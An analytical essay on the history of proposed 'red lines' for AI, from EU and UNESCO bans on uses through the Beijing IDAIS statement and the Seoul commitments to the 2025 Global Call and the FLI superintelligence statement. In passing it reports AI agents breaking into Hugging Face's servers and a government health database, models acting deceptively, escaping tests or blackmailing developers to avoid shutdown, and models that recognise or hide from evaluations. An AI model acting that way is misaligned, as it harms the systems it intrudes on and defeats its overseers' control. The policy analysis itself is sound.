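An early example comes from The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which a coalition of privacy campaigners issued in Brussels. One clause forbids national governments to "establish or maintain" a general-purpose score on their citizens. Setting up such a score breaks the rule even if no official ever uses it. One could test whether a score is general-purpose by asking how many areas of life it affects. A credit score that only lenders see would be allowed, but not a single number that decides loans, school places and train tickets. The campaigners named no enforcer, but hoped that governments would write the guidelines into law.

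### Two early attempts to cover both dangers

The same guidelines contain a "termination obligation", which catastrophic-risk researchers still cite. It requires an institution to shut down its AI system "if human control of the system is no longer possible". In its explanatory memorandum, The Public Voice called this the ultimate statement of accountability. More than 150 experts and 40 organisations endorsed the guidelines, according to EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence to be Released in Brussels* (2018).

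The trigger in this clause is badly placed, because people who have lost control of a system may also be unable to switch it off. A September 2018 draft published by EPIC, the American privacy group behind the coalition, had an earlier trigger, under which institutions were to act if they "will lose control". That is harder to test, because somebody has to predict the loss, but it would leave time to act.

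An expert group advising the European Commission, the AI HLEG, also tried to write red lines that year. It assigned the task to the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and to Urs Bergmann, an algorithm developer at the retailer Zalando. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, they proposed several, including autonomous-weapons research, citizen scoring, automated face identification and AI that operates in disguise. Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* noted that a leaked draft listed applications that "should not happen on EU-territory". The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, published in December 2018, called these "critical concerns" instead. The final version of April 2019 contained neither of the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable".

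Metzinger blamed industry, which held half of the 52 seats, counting lobbying associations. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC said the head of Digitaleurope, a technology lobby, had made sure the term was removed. Digitaleurope's head declined to comment. Metzinger and Pachl were on the losing side, so their account is one-sided, but the leaked draft confirms that the wording changed.

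The ethics scholars Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, as well as companies, objected to parts of the text. The December draft had a short passage on "longer-term concerns", such as AI that improves itself without supervision, which the group thought very unlikely but potentially very harmful. Four years before the pause letter, Dignum and Floridi threatened to withdraw if this warning about superintelligence stayed, and only a footnote remained. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment. He had helped Metzinger draft text that the group did not use.

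### Bans on uses: Brussels and UNESCO

The Commission then began drafting a law, and campaigners revived the term. In January 2021 European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, sent six commissioners a letter signed by 61 other organisations. The signatories included the AI Now Institute, Amnesty International and Liberty, which all later signed the open letter to Rishi Sunak.

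EDRi's *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines* (2021) covers five areas but requests a clear ban in only two, biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing. The signatories would have accepted a moratorium on AI at borders until independent assessors had checked the technology against human-rights standards. They wanted legal limits on AI in welfare decisions and on risk scores in criminal courts. So from early on, campaigners used "red lines" for both bans and ordinary restrictions.

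In March, 116 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission in support, as EDRi's *116 MEPs agree* (2021) reported. A month later, in EDRi's *Open letter AI and fundamental rights* (2021), the campaigners complained that the exceptions in a leaked draft of the law were so broad that they undermined "the very principle of a prohibition".

In November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO adopted a recommendation on AI ethics. UNESCO (2022) says that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* reported this as a ban, but states apply the recommendation voluntarily. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that some of them were known to use AI for this kind of surveillance. The recommendation included no test for violations and no means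 of enforcement, which probably explains why so many governments could agree to it.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally bans social scoring and some kinds of emotion detection and biometric surveillance. The bans took effect in February 2025, but member states had until August to choose a regulator (Aronssohn, 2025, *EU sets out guidance on banning harmful AI uses*). A practice could therefore be illegal for six months in a country that had not yet chosen anyone to enforce the ban.

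### Limits on systems: the Beijing statement

In March 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They agreed on a list of red lines, and the next day presented it to senior Chinese officials, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

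- have the ability to duplicate or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and help;
- act to "unduly increase its power and influence";
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

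The last item helps keep the tests for the other items reliable, because a system that hides its abilities would pass those tests. The list does not mention scoring, surveillance or discrimination.

The scientists said much more about enforcement than UNESCO had. They wanted governments to register large training runs, and to let a company into global markets only if an international audit found its home country's rules strict enough. Developers would have to use rigorous tests, numerical guarantees or mathematical proof to show that their systems would not cross the red lines.

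AI systems may already have crossed the red line on cyberattacks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026 without anyone telling them to, and a system that can do that can probably cause serious losses too.

### Seoul and the companies' thresholds

Two months after the Beijing meeting, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu, made voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. In the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risks below those thresholds.

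Many people called these thresholds red lines. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, used the term in the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* applied it to governments' parallel promise to develop shared thresholds.

A risk threshold is a level of danger at which extra duties begin. Suppose a company finds that its new model can give an amateur useful help with a virus. It has reached a threshold, so it adds filters, decides that the remaining risk is acceptable and releases the model. A red line would bar the company from releasing a model that still gave such help, however useful the model was otherwise.

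The promise not to deploy "at all" comes close to a red line, but the company sets the threshold, runs the test and enforces the result. Companies' own safety frameworks work similarly. The Global Call for AI Red Lines quotes OpenAI's rule that it will "halt further development" of models with a critical level of cyber-offence ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI can resume work once it has written a standard it considers adequate.

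A moratorium also stops an activity, but only for a time or until a condition is met. According to EDRi's *EU privacy regulators and Parliament demand AI and biometrics red lines*, a European Parliament committee once proposed permanently banning the automated analysis of people's gait and voice, but suspending police facial recognition for a limited time.

| Type of rule | What a developer or user must do | What would make the activity acceptable | Example |
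|---|---|---|---|
| Red line | Never do it | Nothing, short of changing the rule | A ban on social scoring |
| Risk threshold | Add safeguards, and stop if they fail | Adequate safeguards | The Seoul commitments |
| Moratorium | Stop for now | A date, or a condition that somebody meets | The pause letter of 2023 |
| Ordinary regulation | Continue under conditions | Compliance with the conditions | Bias tests for hiring software |

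### Uses and behaviours

By March 2025 the World Economic Forum (2025) was using "red lines" for both harmful uses of AI and harmful behaviour by AI systems. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI website, explains the difference. Limits on use prohibit people from using a system in certain ways, even if it is capable of them, while limits on behaviour specify what a developer's system must never do, even when a user asks.

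A red line on surveillance can limit either how people use AI or how an AI system behaves. A limit on use would forbid a city from using AI to track people through its streets. A limit on behaviour would require a home-security assistant to refuse its owner's request to track the neighbours. An inspector can check the first by looking at what the city did, but to check the second, a regulator needs to know how the assistant would respond to any request, including one designed to get past its safeguards.

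The OECD post concedes that developers of current language models "probably" cannot prove this. It argues that they should have to anyway, just as a nuclear operator must show that a reactor is safe before starting it. That position is coherent, but in practice it could mean a moratorium on advanced models until somebody invents a method of proof. Zvi Mowshowitz had made the same complaint about the pause letter's standard of proof.

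Limits on how AI is used suit researchers who study present harms better, because they make clear which person or institution is responsible. Limits on how AI behaves also bind people, since developers have to build systems that comply, but wording such as "no AI system should" makes this harder to see.

### Live facial recognition

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, forbids police to identify people remotely in public places by matching their faces or other biometric data in real time. Police may still do so to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. A country must first pass its own law permitting these uses, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each one beforehand.

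If police connect a railway station's cameras to matching software, they may use it to look for a kidnapped girl, with a judge's approval, but not for a shoplifter. If they search the recordings the next day, looser rules apply instead of the ban, because the matching is no longer live. Selling the software is legal in either case, because the ban applies only to police use.

All four parts of the rule are in place, which is not true of most red lines. Whether it counts as a red line depends on how one describes what it prohibits. The Act permits live facial recognition by police in some circumstances, with a judge weighing each request much as under ordinary regulation, but it bans the use of live facial recognition to catch shoplifters absolutely. Supporters can turn any rule with exceptions into a red line by describing what it prohibits narrowly enough.

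EDRi's letter of January 2021 gives a good reason to reject the narrower description. To find one girl, the software has to scan the face of everyone who walks through the station. The campaigners saw the scanning itself as the harm, whoever the police were looking for.

### Autonomous self-replication

The OECD post suggests that self-replication is easier to define than power-seeking because it involves identifiable actions. A system must obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), find a computer large enough to run them, and start the copy. Power-seeking is vaguer, since an assistant that requests more computing time to finish a job also gains resources.

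Some cases are still hard to classify. The post recommends defining what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then narrowing the gap between them. An AI agent that starts helper copies on its developer's servers for a user-approved task is presumably acceptable, while one that sends its weights to a server it has broken into is not. The case is less clear when an agent built on a freely downloadable model rents a server with its user's credit card and installs the same model there, because it has stolen nothing but nobody approved the copy.

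The Beijing scientists drew the line at the ability to self-replicate, so a system could cross it without ever copying itself. This gives regulators a chance to act before any harm occurs, but the standard is very strict. Any capable agent built on a downloadable model might already cross the line, because its weights are public and installing software is an ordinary programming task.

The Beijing rule also required human "approval and assistance". The organisers of the Global Call, who give self-replication as an example of a possible red line, mention only "authorization". A company that approves a training run in which AI systems design and build their successor without further help would therefore break the Beijing rule but not the later one. Because AI is doing a growing share of AI research, the assistance requirement could determine whether a company's main project is legal.

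A tester could put the model in a sealed network, with its weights and a spare server within reach, and see whether it copies itself. Copying would be a clear result, but a model that doesn't copy itself may be unable to, may have refused on this occasion, or may have recognised the test.

The proposed penalty, losing access to foreign markets, would worry a company that sells its models abroad but not a laboratory that keeps its most capable system for its own research.

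## The Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched on 22 September 2025, asked governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. Unlike the earlier red lines written in Brussels and Beijing, the text that people signed did not name any specific prohibitions. This helped attract an unusually broad group of signatories, but left it unclear what they wanted prohibited.

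### What people signed

The Global Call for AI Red Lines has fewer than 200 words. Most of the dangers it names appear in one sentence, which warns that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities and escalate" six risks: engineered pandemics, disinformation, large-scale manipulation of people including children, threats to national and international security, mass unemployment, and systematic human rights violations.

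The word "escalate" suits a cross-camp statement because it implies that the risks already exist. Present-harm researchers have studied disinformation and rights violations for years. But the sentence connects these harms to AI that surpasses people, which leaves out harms from crude programs, such as one that wrongly stops a family's benefits. The organisers' press release has a similar slant, describing recent cases of AI-driven delusion and suicide as "only early glimpses of far greater dangers".

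In a separate paragraph on loss of control, the organisers observe that some systems have already behaved deceptively and that companies are still giving them more autonomy. They report that "many experts" expect meaningful human control to become increasingly difficult in the coming years, which a cautious signer could accept as a fact about what experts believe.

The last paragraph calls for an agreement on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Some of its wording favours certain prohibitions over others. The agreement should prevent "universally unacceptable risks", which may not include mass surveillance, since governments that watch their citizens with AI evidently accept it. It should also hold "all advanced AI providers" to "shared thresholds", but a city that buys ordinary face-matching software isn't such a provider, and a threshold,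 as companies use the word, usually permits a dangerous model once it has adequate safeguards.

### Examples that nobody had to endorse

Only the FAQ on the campaign's website gives examples of what a red line might forbid. It listed eight at launch. The organisers later published a longer version with ten, probably between March and July 2026, since it cites a report from March and describes a UN meeting in July as upcoming.

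| Example of a prohibition | Launch FAQ | 2026 FAQ |
|---|---|---|
| Letting AI decide on nuclear launches | Yes | Unchanged |
| Lethal weapons without meaningful human control | Yes | Unchanged |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Yes | Unchanged |
| AI that passes itself off as human | Yes | Unchanged |
| AI that generates child sexual abuse material or manipulates minors | No | Added |
| Superhuman persuasion used on large populations | No | Added |
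| Uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Yes | Specifies three kinds of attack |
| AI that helps develop weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Unchanged |
| Self-replication or major self-improvement without authorisation | Yes | Unchanged |
| AI that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control | Yes | Unchanged |

Both versions state that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and leave scientists and diplomats to define them. Signatories have therefore not endorsed any ban on surveillance, impersonation or AI that helps people make pandemic weapons.

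The organisers also changed the historical precedents they cite. At launch they cited the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that hostile states can cooperate. A commenter objected that the convention had no means of verification and that the Soviet Union had secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing it. An organiser promised to look into adding a caveat. The 2026 version still cites the convention without a caveat, but adds the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. It also adds the treaty banning landmines, which smaller countries and campaigners achieved without the largest military powers. The landmine treaty is a less useful precedent for AI, because a ban without the United States and China would exclude the countries where most of the leading developers work.

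### Why the organisers left things out

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French Center for AI Safety, was one of the two lead organisers. He explained the drafting in online discussions after the launch.

The organisers hesitated for a long time over whether to use the word "extinction". Segerie said they left it out because it would have stopped most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. They wrote instead about losing meaningful human control, which he described as the precursor to most worst-case scenarios, including extinction. Early signatories had also told them that policymakers and the public would find this wording more concrete.

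Some commenters who feared catastrophe were disappointed, while others thought the word "extinction" invited jokes about science fiction and distracted people from the loss of control that would come first. "Human control" has the opposite problem, because it can mean something quite modest. A health minister might sign while thinking of a doctor who overrules a faulty diagnostic program, while Segerie was thinking of systems that nobody can stop.

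Segerie wrote that including even one specific prohibition in the statement "would have been likely suicidal for the whole project". Even the core team, a few like-minded colleagues, could not agree on the wording of one, so they had little hope of getting several hundred dignitaries to agree by email. Segerie also thought some of the versions the team considered would have done more harm than good.

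Segerie and his colleagues used vagueness differently from the Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statement named one danger but no remedy. They named a type of remedy and a deadline, but did not specify the remedy's content.

### Habryka's objection

The sharpest criticism came from Oliver Habryka, who also worries about catastrophe and runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit behind a forum where many catastrophic-risk researchers post. As he read the website, he kept expecting the next paragraph to name a red line. He thought the organisers might as well have urged governments "to govern AI well" by the end of 2026. Hardly anyone would disagree with that, and even OpenAI's Sam Altman says he wants regulation.

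Segerie pointed to the examples in the FAQ. Habryka answered that they didn't help, because a red line needs a clear threshold that triggers drastic action, and almost none of the examples had one. AI was already in use for mass surveillance, and a model had arguably already crossed the line on weapons of mass destruction. To show how little the format ruled out, he made up three more:

- a ban on AI systems that threaten the jobs of any substantial fraction of the population;
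- a ban on AI systems that communicate anything inaccurate or that people use for propaganda;
- a ban on developing AI systems that take water from nearby communities with a shortage.

Habryka considered all three policies terrible and assumed that the organisers would too. But he found nothing in the call or its FAQ that distinguished these policies from the official examples. He concluded that the organisers wanted a fairly narrow set of policies but had hidden this behind a general phrase, which felt "quite sneaky" to him. He expected conflict later, when people discovered that they had signed up to "drastically different things".

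He was too hard on some of the examples. Handing a nuclear launch decision to a machine has a clear meaning, even if no foreign inspector could easily check for it. A ban on impersonation is easier to test, since an inspector can see whether a chatbot tells users it is a chatbot. But he was right to criticize the prohibition on systems that "facilitate" weapons of mass destruction, because a model that explains a page of a chemistry textbook facilitates them slightly.

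His first mock example also supports his last point better than he may have intended. The call lists mass unemployment among the risks that red lines should address, so a trade unionist could sign it sincerely hoping for something like a ban on AI that threatens many people's jobs.

Segerie replied that the call was far from generic, because the signatories had asked for an international agreement, hard prohibitions instead of more testing, and enforcement, all by a fixed date. He also offered some stricter lines. One would ban the release of any system that an expert panel gave a non-trivial probability of killing everyone. Under another, taken from OpenAI's safety framework, the company would halt development if AI sped up its research so much that a new generation of models took a fifth as long as in 2024, and would not resume until it had specified adequate safeguards.

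He also defended arbitrary thresholds. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants might tolerate a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, he argued, and having some number matters more than having exactly the right one. A technical body could set the equivalent for AI and revise it as the science improved. This answers the complaint that any line would be arbitrary, but nobody has data on AI catastrophes comparable to the parts tests and flight records that aircraft engineers use to estimate failure rates. Segerie also described a threshold as the point at which developers must be vigilant, add safeguards "or even halt development". That is looser than his own FAQ, which defines a red line as a prohibition "under any circumstances".

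His weakest reply was that the FAQ made it "pretty clear what people are signing on for". The FAQ's disclaimer about specific red lines contradicts this. He partly conceded the point elsewhere, allowing that Habryka might be right about future conflict and that negotiations could be painful. But he considered the call only a first step, and he thought 300 media reports that Nobel laureates wanted global rules for AI were a good result even if the policy never came about.

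The organisers had already seen a small example of the conflict Habryka predicted. A representative at the UN Security Council had suggested that AI must never lower the barriers to acquiring prohibited weapons. Segerie replied that his campaign had not been advocating that red line, and that some red lines were "pretty useless". Because the call asked governments to choose the prohibitions, its organisers should have expected some bad choices.

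### The launch and the signatories

Three organisations initiated the campaign and ran it at its launch: Segerie's centre in Paris, The Future Society (a non-profit that advises governments on AI), and Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. They had help from 20 partners. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society was the other lead organiser.

The journalist Maria Ressa announced the call at the UN's meeting for its 80th anniversary. HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes Segerie telling reporters that if nations could not yet agree on what to do with AI, "they must at least agree on what AI must never do". Three days later he and Iliadis discussed red lines at UN headquarters with Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre said at the discussion that the call represented "a very strong consensus", according to Communications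 of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*. The consensus was that governments should draw some lines, which is much easier to agree on than where to draw them.

Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) compared such appeals to "experts screaming into the void" and described the United States and China as unlikely to slow down to enact red lines.

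| | Launch, September 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent individuals | More than 200 | More than 300 |
| Organisations | 70 | More than 90 |
| Former heads of state and ministers | 9 | 11 |

Most signatories had therefore signed by the launch, as expected for an invitation-only campaign that had recruited privately for months.

The signatories are more notable for their range than their number. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security; the director general of Reporters Without Borders; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and UN human rights chief; and several prominent Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao. Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu, signed as an organisation. At least one well-known AI ethics scholar, Kate Crawford, also signed.

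PauseAI and the Center for AI Safety signed the call, as did Connected by Data, which had helped organise the 2023 letter criticising Rishi Sunak's summit for its focus on remote existential risks. Connected by Data is very unlikely to have signed a sentence about extinction, so its signature is good evidence that the organisers' wording won support from people concerned with present harm, though it doesn't show which red lines Connected by Data wants.

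### Choosing the lines

The organisers then tried to define what they had left unspecified. Within six months they had held six workshops, two in Paris and one each in New York, London, Singapore and Delhi, and had spoken with diplomats from more than 20 countries.

The best-documented workshop was a closed-door meeting of 76 experts from 16 countries, held in London on 4 December 2025. Participants included people from governments, leading AI companies, UNESCO and the OECD. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) groups their ideas into seven areas. Some participants wanted to ban systems that update their own weights as they run, or that communicate with each other in hidden codes. Others wanted to stop AI from deciding criminal sentences or targeting people for their political beliefs. None of these proposals had the whole group's agreement.

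The participants ran into many of the difficulties that Habryka had raised. They noted that companies were already using AI to improve AI, so any limit on self-improvement would be arbitrary and contentious. A rule that a person must approve each military strike would be hard to verify, because an inspector cannot easily tell whether that person considered the strike or just pressed the button. Many participants feared that red lines would remain symbolic without technical means of checking compliance.

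The participants also doubted the call's main demand. Less than three months after the launch, they broadly agreed that working through existing laws, government purchasing and national regulators was more realistic than waiting for an ambitious treaty. They expected governments to avoid binding international limits while competing over AI.

In the 2026 FAQ, the organisers wrote that the same six areas had "surfaced independently" at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This overstates the workshops' independence, since they grew out of one campaign and participants could read its list of examples beforehand. The six areas omit two of London's seven: AI control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice. The discussion of human rights covered political surveillance, predictive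 policing and the right to challenge an automated decision, which are central to present-harm research.

The organisers added some present harms raised at the workshops to their examples. The 2026 FAQ includes the London participants' proposal for child-rights assessments before companies release products for children, but it doesn't mention criminal sentences or the right to challenge a decision. Mass surveillance is still an example, as it was at launch.

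This probably results from the organisers' method. They describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", and almost every government wants to stop terrorists from making a virus and to prevent child abuse, but far fewer would give up tools for watching their opponents. The London participants noted that rights-based red lines would have limited reach in a world with many non-democratic states. People who signed because of the words "systematic human rights violations" may therefore find that the red lines closest to their concern are dropped first.

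### Delhi and Geneva

The organisers had a plan for reaching agreement in 2026. States would endorse some initial red lines at February's AI summit in Delhi. A new UN scientific panel could publish a brief on clear, verifiable red lines. In July, a UN meeting in Geneva would include wide consultation and list red lines in its outcome document.

At Delhi, red lines were a topic for side events. AI Safety Connect held a workshop on 18 February that built on the call. IT for Change's *Panel Discussion Towards a Multilateral Agreement on Enforcing Red Lines* records a panel on that subject organised by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which is better known for work on AI's present social effects. So at least the term "red lines" had supporters among both ethics and safety researchers.

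The governments settled for a milder final declaration, in which 86 countries and two international organisations called for "safe, robust and trustworthy" AI, according to Al Jundi's *86 Nations Call for Safe and Trustworthy AI at India Summit*. Russell, whose centre had co-organised the call, told Dawn (2026) that the summit's commitments were "not completely inconsequential".

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that "an experiment is being run on our own societies" without a plan or consent (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He wanted any future agreement to put safety first, especially children's safety, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

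Participants at a related side meeting of campaigners, companies and officials called for agreed red lines, a duty on developers to keep their systems controllable, and explicit recognition that human rights law applies to AI (Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*). These requests would serve both ethics and safety researchers, but they were not binding.

### Türk's appeal and the General Assembly

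On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN high commissioner for human rights, told the Human Rights Council that "at a minimum" the countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains must agree on red lines. He also wanted independent verification. "The need for AI governance is widely acknowledged," he said. "But where is the action?" His question suggests that no list of red lines had been agreed in Geneva.

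Türk (2026), in *HRC 63*, combined the concerns of the two groups more directly than the call does. He shared the fear that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity", the kind of phrase Segerie had avoided, and also wanted governments to consider AI's effects on jobs, democracy and the environment. He suggested where one line might lie, calling an AI system "too powerful" if it escapes its test environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, pointed out that both behaviours had precedents, in the Hugging Face break-in and in companies' published tests.

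Türk's choice of countries was sensible, because an agreement among the few states that host the developers or make the chips and chip-making machines could be effective without all 193 UN members. It would still need the United States and China. His speech shows that the Global Call's central idea had reached a senior UN official, but he did not mention the campaign and may have got the idea elsewhere. According to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026), countries were meanwhile bringing competing proposals on AI to the council.

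Two weeks later, AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. That day Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The UN's scientific panel had just published an account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. These incidents probably did more than any open letter to hold governments' attention.

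The American position was a serious obstacle to the call's demand. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His speech is hard to reconcile with the organisers' 2026 FAQ, which had listed Vice President Vance among the leaders who supported binding international guardrails. The United States made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, however.

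Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission went further without the two powers, calling for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). This was the closest governments had come to the "coalition of the willing" in the organisers' plan. However, mandatory testing is ordinary regulation, and becomes part of a red line only if nobody may build or use a model that fails.

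Some campaigners now wanted to go beyond red lines and halt all work on frontier AI. The Business and Human Rights Centre publicised their demand in *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

### The deadline in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement that the signatories wanted by the end of that year. On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework to manage AI risks within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). His deadline is almost eleven months after the call's. The next day he told the Security Council that states needed to agree on common safety baselines and ways to verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). He also repeated his request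 to negotiate a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, one of the FAQ's original examples.

The signatories demanded red lines in operation, with enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers' plan, described in the FAQ, had always been less ambitious. They hoped that by then either the UN General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would open talks on a binding treaty. This was more realistic, since arms-control treaties usually take years, but a signatory who read only the call could reasonably have expected a finished agreement by the deadline.

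Guterres leaves office at the end of December. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), by five policy specialists, argues that the choice of his successor is critical for how the UN deals with AI. One of the five, Marc Rotenberg, signed the call.

The Future Society drew up a list of opportunities after the London workshop. The only date left on it was the G20 summit, which the United States is hosting in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

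## A ban on superintelligence: the October 2025 statement and its 2026 successor

On 22 October 2025, a month after the launch of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a prohibition with no end date on a kind of AI that nobody had built, whereas in 2023 FLI had asked companies to pause for at least six months.

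The signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", with two conditions for lifting it. The first is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers "will" build it safely and keep it controllable. The second is "strong public buy-in".

### What the signers endorsed

In a longer paragraph above that sentence, headed "Context", the Future of Life Institute wrote that many leading AI companies aimed to build superintelligence within a decade, and that this had raised concerns. The concerns begin with people becoming economically obsolete and powerless, continue with lost liberties and dignity and threats to national security, and end with "potential human extinction".

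Signers endorsed only the sentence. The list of concerns is in a context paragraph under a separate heading, where FLI reports only that people have them. A bishop worried about dignity and an admiral worried about national security can therefore both sign without accepting each other's reasons. Andrew Critch and his colleagues had separated their demands from their arguments in much the same way in the deepfake letter.

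Signers can't ignore the paragraph altogether, though, because it contains the only definition of superintelligence.

### What the prohibition would cover

The context paragraph defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The Future of Life Institute's launch press release used a weaker definition, AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. Suppose a future model beats everyone at mathematics, programming, law and medicine, but is no better than an ordinary manager at running an organisation or winning an argument. It might meet the press release's definition but not the context paragraph's. Jeffrey Ladish, a signer whom Mowshowitz quotes, had the stricter definition in mind when he wrote of systems that could out-think people in every strategic domain, including persuasion, hacking and politics.

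Even under the stricter definition, a developer finds out what a model can do only after training it, a problem the pause letter also had. A prohibition on development has to apply before then, so it must cover systems that might turn out to be superintelligent. Mowshowitz, who signed, reads the prohibition as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. Someone would then have to estimate that chance before each large training run, and FLI didn't suggest who should do this or how.

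FLI also did not say who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus. If a survey found that 80% of AI researchers trusted a company's plan, many of them might work for that company or its rivals. Those researchers know the systems best, but they would also profit most from ending the ban. The word "will" makes the condition stricter, because scientists would have to agree that developers will build superintelligence safely, which is partly a prediction about how companies will behave under pressure.

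Journalists interpreted "strong public buy-in" differently. Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) described a ban lasting "until the public demands it". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* said only that the technology should be "backed by the public". Reuters' wording sets a higher bar, because people often accept things they would never demand. FLI also didn't specify which public it meant. A vote in the United States, for example, would give people in Kenya or China no say.

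Companies can also try to create public support. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed both this statement and the 2024 letter on the right to warn, recalled colleagues at OpenAI saying things like "We need to sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work). If advertising can produce buy-in, the second condition protects people less than it seems to. But advertising can also win votes, and few people consider that a reason to stop holding elections.

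### Signing without fearing extinction

The second condition, public buy-in, matters most to people who doubt that AI will kill anyone. A screenwriter might expect superintelligent systems to obey their owners perfectly, but think a few companies will use them to replace her and nearly everyone she knows. If she is right, scientists could reach the required consensus that the systems are safe and controllable without addressing her concern. Only the second condition gives her a say. It also gives her a reason to sign that doesn't depend on predicting a catastrophe, because she can believe that a few companies shouldn't make such a decision for everyone even if it would turn out well.

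Several prominent signers gave reasons of this kind in the launch press release. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, wrote about human rights and inequality. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained that AI companies wanted to "groom our kids" and "turn us all into slop junkies", and said that this was what they meant by superintelligence. His definition is very different from FLI's, because it describes products that companies were already selling and that a ban on superintelligence would leave on the market.

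Signers also differ on whether the ban should ever end. Yoshua Bengio wants research that would let people "safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry called it a power that people could by definition "neither understand nor control". If so, scientists could never agree that it was controllable. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating it immoral and "completely unnecessary". All three could sign because the text forbids lifting the ban before the conditions are met but doesn't require lifting it afterwards.

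### What the poll measured

According to a poll FLI released with the statement, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and only 5% supported "the current status quo of unregulated development". Max Tegmark, FLI's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence".

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the firm's online survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025 with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The firm asked about "Superhuman AI", which it described to respondents as significantly exceeding the best human performance "across virtually all cognitive tasks", with abilities such as inventing new technologies and outmanoeuvring human organisations. The description also said that proponents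 expected "enormous benefits" and critics warned of "extreme risks". Respondents answered similar questions about "Expert-level AI", meaning systems that work independently and match skilled professionals.

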